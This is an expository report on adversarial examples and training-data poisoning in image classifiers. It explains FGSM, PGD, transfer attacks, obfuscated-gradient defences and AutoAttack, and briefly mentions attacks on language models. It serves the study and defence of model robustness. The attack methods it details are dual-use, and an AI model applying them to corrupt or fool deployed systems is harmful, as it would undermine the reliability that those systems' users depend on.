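# Adversarial examples and the sensitivity of neural networks to small changes in their training data

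## A trained model depends on its input and on its training data

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The usual example is a photograph, such as the panda in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). A network labels the original correctly but gives a different answer for a copy that a person cannot tell apart from it. A less familiar weakness comes from training. A model's behaviour depends on its training examples, so a small change to one of them can make the trained model err on some other, unaltered input.

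In both cases a prediction moves because something it depends on has moved. The same few pieces of mathematics describe both.

### Classifiers, loss and gradients

Most of the controlled experiments use image classifiers, which are functions that take an image and return one label from a fixed list. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each picture is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, so a program receives it as a list of 784 numbers. Each pixel is stored as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. A neural network turns this list into one score per label through many layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and the label with the highest score is the prediction. The weights in those sums are the network's parameters, written together as θ.

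Training sets the parameters. The training set S consists of n examples z₁, …, zₙ, each a pair of an input x and its correct label y. A loss function L(z, θ) measures how badly the network with parameters θ does on example z. The most common choice for classifiers, the cross-entropy loss, converts the scores into probabilities and takes minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct label. A network that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1 on that example; at a probability of 0.1 the loss is about 2.3. Training looks for parameters that make the average loss small:

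θ(S) = the θ that minimises (1/n) · [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)]

The search uses the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes as each parameter increases. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss increases fastest, so the training program repeatedly moves θ a small step in the opposite direction. For each step, it usually computes the gradient on a small batch of examples rather than on all of S.

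Nothing restricts the gradient to parameters. One can hold θ still and ask how the loss changes as each pixel changes, and that second gradient is what an attacker on the input wants. A very small classifier shows both. Suppose there are two labels, +1 and −1, one weight per pixel, and a loss of log(1 + exp(−y θ·x)), where θ·x is the weighted sum of the pixels. (This is logistic regression.) Let s be the probability that the model puts on the wrong label. Then

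gradient with respect to the parameters = −s · y · x

gradient with respect to the input = −s · y · θ

In this model, the parameter gradient is a multiple of the picture, and the input gradient is a multiple of the weights. If training starts from zero weights and each step adds a multiple of a training picture, the final weights are a weighted sum of the training pictures. The direction in which a small change to the input changes the output most is therefore also a weighted sum of the training pictures. Deep networks are far more complicated, but this example gives a reason to expect some connection between sensitivity to the input and sensitivity to the training data.

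### A prediction as a function of two arguments

We can write a prediction as f(x, θ(S)), where x is the input and S is the training set. The learned solution θ(S) is the set of parameter values at the end of training, and f can be any number computed from the trained model, such as the score of one label or the loss on one test input. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) uses almost the same notation. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) divide the process into choosing the data, running the learning algorithm and evaluating the result, and they treat the final number as a function of the chosen data.

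An attacker who changes x leaves the parameters alone. The network runs once more on the altered input, and its predictions on all other inputs stay exactly as they were. A change to S works through the parameters, and since every prediction uses those parameters, every prediction may shift a little. Finding out exactly how much takes a new training run. For small changes, calculus separates the two effects. If δ is the change to the input and S′ is the altered training set,

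f(x + δ, θ(S′)) − f(x, θ(S)) ≈ (gradient of f in x) · δ + (gradient of f in θ) · (θ(S′) − θ(S))

A trained model's prediction can change because its input changes or because its training data changes. The effect of a change in the training data depends on both how the learned parameters move and how sensitive the particular prediction is to movement in that direction. A training example can therefore shift the parameters a lot without changing a given prediction. Influence functions, a tool from statistics, estimate the parameter shift without retraining the model.

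Altering the training set S can mean deleting or adding an example, correcting or corrupting a label, or editing the pixels of one picture. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) make deletion continuous by attaching a weight to each training example's loss. Setting every weight to one gives ordinary training, and setting an example's weight to zero removes it. For weights between zero and one, the learned solution is a function of the weights, and it can be differentiated under suitable smoothness assumptions.

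The definition of θ(S) does not always pick out a single model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, start by assuming that the average loss is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, so that "the θ that minimises" it is unique. The loss of a neural network is not bowl-shaped, and training can end in many different places depending on the random starting values and the order of the batches. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, point out that the architecture, the algorithm and even the random seed can change how much an example matters, and they hold all of these fixed. Chen and colleagues do the same and take θ to be whatever the fixed training procedure returns, even if it is not the lowest point. An experimenter who trains once with an example and once without it, using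 different seeds, may mostly be measuring the effect of the seeds.

The most direct way to measure how a training example affects a model's output on a given input is to remove the example, retrain, and compare the two models on that input. Even with the seed fixed, doing this for every example in a training set of 50,000 images takes 50,000 retraining runs.

Attackers can also be divided by whether they alter x or S. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, distinguishes an adversary who alters the input to a finished model at test time from one who alters the data at training time. Zhao argues that a defence against one need not protect against the other, because training a network to withstand altered inputs does nothing to detect a corrupted training set, and removing outliers from the data guarantees nothing about how the network behaves near a given input. This argument concerns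 what each defence is meant to do, and leaves open whether either one helps or hurts with the other problem in practice.

### The perturbation budget

Without a limit on the change, fooling a classifier is trivial, since one could replace the panda with a bus. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed to an input. To state it one needs a norm, a way of giving the whole change δ a single size. Two norms dominate:

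- The maximum norm, or L-infinity norm, is the largest change to any single value.
- The Euclidean norm, or L2 norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

An image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. Under a maximum-norm budget of 8/255, each value may independently move up or down by as much as 8 of the 256 stored levels. A red value of 120, for example, may become anything from 112 to 128. Even if one counts only whole levels, each value has up to 17 options, so the budget allows up to 17³⁰⁷² images (a number with nearly 3,800 digits), which is too many to check one by one.

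If all 3,072 values change by the full 8/255, the Euclidean norm of the change is 8/255 times the square root of 3,072, or about 1.74. If only one value changes by 8/255, the maximum norm is the same but the Euclidean norm is only 0.03. A Euclidean limit of 0.5 lets an attacker shift a single value by half its range, which is more than the maximum-norm limit allows, or shift every value by about 2.3 levels. A robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which norm and ε were used.

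These budgets are conventional. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for defended models, sets ε to 8/255 in the maximum norm and 0.5 in the Euclidean norm for CIFAR-10, and to 4/255 in the maximum norm for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. ε is meant to be small enough that the true label should stay the same under every allowed change. But the size of a change in these norms is only a crude measure of how noticeable it is to people. Sliding a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet it can change a value at a sharp edge from 0 to 1. Croce and colleagues therefore treat robustness to small norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient.

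In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest Euclidean change that would make the network output a chosen wrong label, with all pixels kept between 0 and 1, rather than fixing a budget in advance. The two formulations are closely related, because an input has a successful perturbation within a budget of ε exactly when its smallest successful perturbation is no larger than ε.

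A limit on changes to training data must state how many examples an attacker may change, as well as how far each may move. Statisticians often write ε for the corrupted share of a dataset, and Koh and Liang use it for a tiny extra weight on one example. Below, ε always means the limit on changes to an input.

### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly when an attacker perturbs them within the budget. Croce and colleagues define this strictly, counting an input only if the prediction is correct for every allowed perturbation. "No change" is one of the allowed perturbations, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

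Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within a given budget. Computing it exactly is intractable in general, so in practice researchers run an attack, which searches for a perturbation that causes a misclassification, and count the correctly classified inputs for which the attack fails. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, and an attack finds adversarial examples for 40 of those 90. The measured robust accuracy is 50%. If a better attack finds adversarial examples for five more, the figure drops to 45%, though the model is the same. Attacks therefore give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certification methods give a lower bound by proving that no perturbation within the budget can change the prediction, but they often fail to find a proof even when the model is robust on that input.

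RobustBench uses AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. This guards against the common mistake of judging a defence strong because a weak attack failed. Robust accuracy measures performance under the worst disturbance in the budget, whereas tests with blur or random noise average over disturbances that were not chosen to cause an error.

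In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) describes clean and robust accuracy as the standard pair of figures for reporting a defence, but objects that they don't show how much the defence reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. Measuring that reduction also requires the clean accuracy of a comparable undefended model.

### Two meanings of "adversarial training example"

The phrase "adversarial training example" can refer to two nearly opposite things, depending on which two words one reads together.

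An adversarial training example can mean an adversarial example that the model's developer adds to the training data to harden the model. The developer alters an input so that the current model gets it wrong, keeps the correct label, and trains on the result. Szegedy and colleagues tried this by mixing a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples into the training set, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) also uses the phrase "training on adversarial examples".

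The phrase "adversarial training example" can mean a training example that an attacker has altered to harm any model trained on it, which is how Koh and Liang use it. The alteration is meant to change what the model learns so that it makes a mistake on a different, unaltered input. The altered image doesn't need to fool a model itself.

In this report, an *adversarial example* is an altered input that a trained model gets wrong. *Adversarial training* means training a model on new adversarial examples generated against it as it learns, so that it fits both the original inputs and the worst altered inputs within the allowed size of change. A *perturbed training example* is one altered to harm the model trained on it. Perturbing training examples is a form of *data poisoning*, which covers any deliberate change to training data meant to alter what the trained model does, including adding examples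 and assigning false labels.

### How the two lines of research met

The study of training-data sensitivity began in statistics. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, introduced a measure of how much each data point influences a fitted regression. It compares the least-squares estimates with and without the point, and expresses the distance between them in terms of the confidence region around the original estimate. Cook showed that one fit is enough to compute this for every point, because the measure depends only on how badly the point fits the model and how much weight its position gives it. In security research, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, asked which added point would most damage a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for a boundary with a wide margin between two classes. Their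 attacker gives the point a false label, then moves it step by step in the direction that most increases the loss on held-out data, updating the trained solution after each step.

Research on adversarial examples in deep networks began separately. Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term in a paper about how networks represent images, using it for inputs that violate the assumption that images very close to a correctly classified picture get the same label. Koh and Liang then connected the two lines of research by applying influence functions, a tool from statistics, to modern classifiers. They used these functions to make changes to training images that were invisible, like the earlier changes to test images. They noted that their attack was mathematically equivalent to the one by Biggio and colleagues, whose changes had been visible, and presented it as the training-set counterpart of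 attacks on test inputs. Both kinds of attack raise the loss on a test input by following a gradient with respect to pixels. In Koh and Liang's version, the pixels belong to a training image, so the gradient has to account for how they affect the trained model's parameters.

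## How a small change to an input flips a prediction

Even a classifier that only computes a weighted sum of its inputs has adversarial examples if the sum has enough terms. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* made this point when adversarial examples were usually attributed to overfitting and the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. This argument is still the easiest way to see why changes too small to notice can matter so much.

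### Many small changes add up

Suppose a classifier computes a score w·x, with one weight for each input value, and picks the label by the sign of the score. Changing x by δ changes the score by w·δ. Under a maximum-norm budget, each value can move by up to ε whatever the others do. An attacker who wants a lower score therefore lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one, each by the full ε. The score falls by

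ε · (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

and no allowed change does more.

Suppose a model has 1,000 inputs, weights that are all 0.01 in size (some positive, some negative) and ε = 0.05. Changing one input by ε in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by only 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, but doing this to all 1,000 inputs reduces it by 0.5. A score of 0.3, in favour of the correct label, would fall to −0.2, and the prediction would flip.

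If a coin toss instead decides whether each input moves up or down by the same 0.05, roughly half of the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. With 1,000 inputs, one group typically outnumbers the other by about √1,000, or 32. The net shift is therefore about 0.016, the amount 32 inputs would produce if they all moved the score in the same direction, and a score of 0.3 hardly changes.

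The gap grows with the square root of the number of inputs. If n contributions of size a all have the same sign, they add up to n·a. If their signs are random, the square of their sum is n·a² on average, because the products of different contributions average out to zero, so the sum itself is typically about √n·a. The ratio between the two is √n: 32 for 1,000 inputs, 55 for a CIFAR-10 image with its 3,072 values, and 388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. (If the weights differ in size the ratio is smaller, since a few large weights then dominate both sums.)

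The worst-case shift also depends on the size of the weights. If a picture had ten times as many pixels but the weights were a tenth of the size, the worst-case shift would be no larger than before, and only the gap between the effects of chosen and random changes would grow. So high dimension makes adversarial examples possible, but whether a given classifier has them depends on the weights it has learned.

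Simple classifiers trained on real data have weights large enough for a small change to flip a prediction. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, a logistic regression that separates handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of ordinary test digits, and 99% after the worst change of up to ε = 0.25 per pixel. People can still read the changed digits, since nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank. Random noise causes far fewer errors. When Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, the digits became barely legible, but accuracy was still 51%. Changes of about 0.06 per pixel, chosen to cause errors, reduced accuracy to zero.

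### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network is not a weighted sum, but over a short enough distance it behaves much like one. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which comes from the same 2014 paper as the linear argument, treats the loss as linear around the image and makes the worst change for that approximation:

altered image = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

The attacker computes how fast the loss on the correct label changes with each pixel value, keeps only the sign of each rate, and moves every value by ε in the direction that increases the loss. The attacker can ignore the sizes of the rates because each value has its own limit of ε, and moving it by the full ε helps even where the loss rises slowly. For logistic regression, the input gradient is a multiple of the weights, so FGSM finds exactly the worst change within these limits.

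Szegedy and colleagues had solved a slow optimisation problem for every image. FGSM needs only one gradient per image, and it worked well on undefended networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports that a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums, had an error rate of 89.4% on MNIST with ε = 0.25, and its average confidence in the wrong answers was 97.6%. A convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15% on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1.

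A method built for weighted sums can also work on a network with many layers, because most image networks use rectified linear units, which pass on a weighted sum if it is positive and output zero otherwise. As long as a change to the input switches no unit on or off, each score is exactly a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, and the gradient of the score is the list of weights. The argument about w·x then applies with the gradient in place of w. How nonlinear the network is further away doesn't matter, because the attacker stays within ε of the original. Designers like these units because near-linear networks are easy to train, but according to the 2014 paper, the same property makes them easy to perturb.

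The paper also plotted the network's ten scores as an image of a 4 was moved steadily along the FGSM direction. The scores formed long straight segments, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. This suggests that adversarial examples lie in broad regions, which an image enters when it is moved far enough in roughly the right direction. Szegedy and colleagues had proposed that they might instead be scattered through the input space in tiny pockets, like the rational numbers among the reals.

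Later evidence has somewhat weakened the linear explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether images and their FGSM copies lie in the same linear region, meaning a region in which no unit switches on or off. They did not, and the network was more nonlinear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The paper takes this as falsifying the linear explanation. The result rules out the strict version, in which one linear region contains both images. But the small pushes can still add up if the path between the images crosses many small regions whose slopes roughly agree.

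Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, list two more problems with the linear explanation: less linear classifiers have not proved more robust, and researchers have trained reasonably robust networks on high-dimensional images. They see no consensus on why adversarial examples exist. The linear argument is best read as explaining how a tiny change can have a large effect once a network's gradient has many entries of moderate size, not why training produces such gradients.

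### Projected gradient descent

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and then takes a single step to the edge of the perturbation budget. If the loss surface curves along the way, the step can fail to find an adversarial example. *Make Some Noise* (2022) describes networks in which local maxima of the loss very close to the clean image seem to misdirect the FGSM step. The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

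That is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard attack. (The name comes from minimisation, though the attacker climbs the loss.) Under a maximum-norm budget it goes like this:

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point, and move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
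3. Project back into the budget: reset any value that is now more than ε from its original to the nearest allowed value. Also keep all values between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Restart from other random points, and count the attack as successful if any run changes the prediction to a wrong label.

In the earlier example, the red value starts at 120 and may range from 112 to 128. If α is 2 levels and the value has already reached 128, another step upward would take it to 130, and the projection puts it back at 128. The value can come down again if a later gradient points the other way, which can't happen in FGSM because it takes only one step. Under a Euclidean budget, the projection instead shrinks the whole change δ to length ε if it is longer.

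Attacks that take more steps lower accuracy further. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples, and it classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. A similarly trained MNIST network had an accuracy of 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps, and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts.

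Because PGD only climbs, it could get stuck on a poor local maximum, and its result could depend heavily on where it starts. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points within the perturbation limit, yet their final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. They also found successful perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, and the match with that gradient got worse as the perturbations grew. The linear approximation therefore works best for small perturbations, where they noted that the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM and PGD to find similar examples.

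The evidence for the conjecture came from a handful of networks, and a gradient search is only as good as the gradients it follows.

### Perturbations that fool other networks

An attacker needs a network's parameters to compute its gradients. A perturbation computed from those gradients might not fool any other network, because training involves chance, including which examples end up in the training set. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by splitting the 60,000 MNIST training images in half. They trained two networks of different shapes on the first half and one on the second. For each network, they altered the test images just enough to make it misclassify every one, then tested the other two networks on those altered images.

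Across the two halves, these minimal perturbations caused error rates of 5.1% to 8.2%. Random noise of similar size caused error rates of 2.2% to 2.6%, barely above the networks' ordinary rate of about 2%. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel without changing their direction, the error rates across halves rose to between 22% and 50%. Noise of that size still caused error rates below 3%.

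The perturbations did several times more harm than noise to a network trained on other pictures, so they weren't just exploiting accidents of one training run. Networks trained on separate samples of the same kind of data must share some of their weak directions. Chance still plays a part, since more than nine in ten of the minimal perturbations failed to fool the second network. That is partly because a minimal perturbation stops just past the first network's decision boundary, the surface where its predicted label changes, and may not cross the second network's boundary if it lies in a slightly different place. Enlarging the perturbation removes much of this effect. Even then, perturbations made for one of the two networks trained on the same half of the data fooled the other far more often, with error rates of 96% and 98%, so sharing a training set clearly makes perturbations more likely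 to carry over.

In logistic regression, the most sensitive direction is a weighted sum of the training pictures, so two large samples of handwritten digits will give similar directions. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* proposes that deep networks are also sensitive in similar directions because they all come to resemble the linear classifier that one would learn from the data. To test this, the paper compared a maxout network's wrong labels on adversarial examples made for it with the labels other models gave. When both models erred, a linear classifier gave the same wrong label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. A network of radial basis functions, which respond only near particular points and are much less linear, did so 54.3% of the time. A later proposal attributes the shared sensitivity to non-robust features in the data, which any network will learn because they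 help to predict the label.

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, estimated that the adversarial directions around an input span about 25 dimensions, which leaves plenty of room for two models' directions to overlap. They also found that different models' decision boundaries lie close together, whether or not the direction is adversarial. But they constructed cases in which perturbations do not transfer between models at all. Mądry and colleagues found limits to transfer in practice. PGD examples made on an ordinary copy of their CIFAR-10 network left the adversarially trained one at 86.0% accuracy, close to its accuracy on clean images, while those made on a second adversarially trained copy reduced it to 64.2%.

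Transfer also means that hiding a model's parameters or gradients is a weak defence. An attacker can train a substitute model, create adversarial examples for it, and use them on the real target.

### False robustness from obstructed gradients

A weak attack can make a poor defence look strong. Mądry and colleagues cite an extreme case in which an earlier paper reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 against FGSM alone. With ε just over 0.5, an attacker can already turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier could tell them apart.

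When a defence fails, it has often made the gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels before classifying the image. The classifier's output then stays constant under most tiny changes to the input and jumps when a pixel crosses a rounding threshold. The gradient is zero wherever the output is constant, so FGSM and PGD have no direction to follow, but small changes can still cause a jump to a wrong label.

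In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called such gradients obfuscated and described three ways defences produce them. A step like rounding leaves gradients missing or incorrect. Random changes to the network or the input make every gradient a noisy sample. Defences that run the image through many rounds of computation can make gradients vanish or explode.

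They also found a way around each defence. For rounding and similar steps, the attacker runs the defence normally in the forward direction but computes the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged. The rounded image is close to the original, so this gives a usable direction, though the attack may need more iterations. For randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. For long chains of computation, the attacker uses a change of variables to avoid differentiating through them.

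Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading conference, in 2018. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks broke six of those completely and one partially, while staying within the perturbation limit that each defence's developers had chosen. Four of the seven, when used alone, fell to 0% accuracy. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues did not rely on obfuscated gradients and kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

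The paper lists five warning signs, all of them results that should not occur if an attack works properly:

- A one-step attack beats an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the gradients beats one that has it.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

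Researchers soon began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs do not cover every case, so a defence can pass all five checks and still appear robust because of bad gradients. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might be incomplete.

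### How AutoAttack became the usual test

Gradients can also fail by accident. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced one common failure to the cross-entropy loss that PGD usually climbs. The gradient of this loss shrinks as the probability of the correct label approaches 1. If a classifier with two labels gives the correct one a score of 5 and the wrong one a score of 0, the wrong label has a probability of about 0.7%, and the gradient is small but usable. Multiplying all the classifier's scores by 100 leaves every prediction the same, but the probability of the wrong label falls to about 10⁻²¹⁷. This rounds to zero in single precision, so the gradient is exactly zero too. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence in nearly this state. PGD was ineffective against it until they divided its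 scores by a constant.

The other failure was PGD's fixed step size, which someone has to choose and may choose badly. Auto-PGD instead starts with a step of 2ε and halves it at set checkpoints if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. After each halving, it resumes from the best point found so far. Auto-PGD can also use a new loss that divides the gap between the correct score and the best wrong score by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so the loss does not depend on the scale of the scores. Over 43 defended models, switching from cross-entropy to the new loss lowered the average robust accuracy measured by Auto-PGD from 54.0% to 48.5%.

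AutoAttack combines Auto-PGD on each of the two losses with two other attacks. One, from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The other, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients, so a zero gradient does not stop it.

Croce and Hein ran the package on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, without tuning it for any of them. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. These results explain much of the package's success. Developers had been choosing and tuning the attacks on their own defences, and the package gave them a test that needed only modest compute and no such choices. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically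 Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the RobustBench leaderboard covered more than 120 models. It lists each model's best known accuracy beside the AutoAttack figure.

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a *minimal* test. A fixed set of attacks, unlike an attacker, cannot adapt to a defence designed to stop it. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts more than 50 published defences that were later broken by attacks designed for them. It adds that public leaderboards avoided part of the problem by refusing defences that are hard to evaluate, such as those with random or non-differentiable components.

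Even a good attack can fail because of how it is implemented. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attacks on nine networks, giving each attack the same number of passes through the model. They scored each attack by how close it came to the best result any of the attacks achieved, across a range of perturbation budgets. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attributed such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A developer who used the weaker version could mistakenly report that a model is robust. Because the scores are relative to the best results among these attacks, they can't reveal a weakness that all 102 miss.

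Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that robustness to small bounded changes remains largely unsolved after a decade, and that many evaluations of defences still lack rigour. They consider language models harder to defend. The size of the change to the input usually has no limit, since any text might draw out a harmful answer, and there is no exact test of whether an answer is harmful. Text also comes in discrete pieces, so an attacker cannot change a word by a small step along a gradient, and in the tests they cite, people still found better attacks than automated searches did. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* predicts that outside researchers will break fewer language-model defences than they did image-classifier defences, because attacks on large models cost much more to run.

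## What in the training data makes a model sensitive to its inputs

Gradient attacks work because training leaves a network with scores that change steeply in some directions. Researchers still disagree about why. Some attribute it to patterns in the images, others to wrong labels, and a newer explanation is that it results from how the network represents what it learns in a limited number of dimensions. Experiments support each explanation, and more than one can be true of the same network.

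### Faint patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary image collections contain patterns that people can't see but that predict the label well. Training rewards a network only for accuracy, so it uses these patterns along with the visible ones. An attacker can reverse the invisible patterns with a small perturbation.

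In their definition, a feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, rescaled to have mean zero and variance one. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) > 0

and it is robustly useful if this stays true when an attacker changes each input as harmfully as the budget allows:

average of the smallest possible y · f(x + δ) > 0

A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary inputs, but its worst-case average is negative, so under attack it points to the wrong label.

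A small example shows why an accurate classifier would rely on such a feature. Suppose each input has two values that are independent and normally distributed within each class. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages only +0.1 and −0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.05. The second value is the better clue because its class averages lie two standard deviations from zero instead of one. A classifier that uses only the first value is right 84% of the time. The best classifier uses both, with weights of 1 and 40, and is right 98.7% of the time. It gives a typical input from the positive class a score of 1 + 4 = 5. Lowering the second value by 0.2 reduces the score by 8, to −3, and flips the prediction, while the same change to the first value reduces the score by only 0.2.

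Ilyas and colleagues prove a general version of this for two classes with bell-shaped distributions. For a given total variance, the best ordinary classifier is least vulnerable when the data vary equally in all directions. An attacker with a Euclidean budget can move an input equally far in any direction, and exploits the extra weight that a classifier fitted to the data gives to directions in which the data vary little.

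### A dataset that makes ordinary training robust

Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to separate the robust features from the rest. They first trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10, assuming it would rely mostly on robust features. Its last internal layer produces a list of numbers, and the network's final scores are weighted sums of them. For each training image, they took another training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps until its last-layer numbers were close to the original's. They gave the adjusted image the original's label. Whatever remains of the random starting image should carry no information about that label.

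They then trained a new network on the adjusted images, using standard training, and tested it on the standard CIFAR-10 test set. As a control, they repeated the whole procedure with a normally trained network in place of the adversarially trained one. Both budgets in the table are Euclidean distances.

| Training data and method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
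|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Images matched to the adversarially trained network, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Images matched to the ordinary network, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised robust accuracy at the smaller budget from 4.5% to 48.2%. The fragility of an ordinarily trained network therefore depends at least partly on its training data. The result also held when the new network had a different architecture, so the images didn't simply encode the first network's weights. But the new network was still much less robust than the adversarially trained one, particularly at the larger budget. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the difference between the adjusted images and the ordinary test images.

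### A dataset in which every label looks wrong

Their other experiment asked whether a network can learn to classify from non-robust features alone. It went like this:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Take each training image and choose a new label for it. In one version the choice is random. In the other it follows a fixed rule, so that every cat becomes a "deer" and every dog a "frog".
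3. Use PGD with a Euclidean budget of 0.5 to change the image until the network gives it the new label.
4. Train a new network on the changed images with their new labels.
5. Test the new network on unchanged images with their true labels.

The training images look mislabelled to a person. Yet the new network classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly after training on the random version and 43.7% after training on the fixed-rule version, compared with 10% for guessing. On Restricted ImageNet, a set of animal photographs in nine broad classes, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

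The fixed-rule version is the stricter test, even though its accuracies are lower. Every training picture that looks like a cat is labeled "deer", so a network that learned visible shapes would classify real cats as deer and do worse than chance. A network that classifies real cats correctly must have learned the faint patterns that PGD added to other pictures to make the first network classify them as cats.

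Shared non-robust features would also explain why perturbations transfer between networks. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule images. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the ones most often fooled by the first network's adversarial examples when trained in the ordinary way instead.

### Objections to the relabelling experiment

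The random version has a flaw. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random relabelling removes its connection with the label, but an attack towards "cat" raises it very slightly, which restores a weak connection that a new network could learn. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this leak with ten linear features that were provably robust. A linear classifier trained on the random version with only those features got 23.5% of ordinary test images right. Goh compares this with 88%, which is the Restricted ImageNet result, but the matching CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, which makes the leak look more serious. The true leak could be larger, since Goh used only linear features. On the fixed-rule version, the same method got 6.8%, which is below chance, so Goh found no leak there and accepted that non-robust features probably account for most of that version's result.

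Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that the perturbations weren't needed. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data, after which it classified 63.1% of test images correctly and misclassified 18,768 of the training images. A new network trained on only those misclassified images, unaltered and labelled with the first network's wrong answers, classified 49.7% of test images correctly. In another experiment, a new network trained on pictures of clothing, labelled by a network that had only learned digits, recognised 91% of MNIST digits. Wallace argues that a trained network's mistakes contain information about the network, so the new network is partly copying the old one, a process known as distillation.

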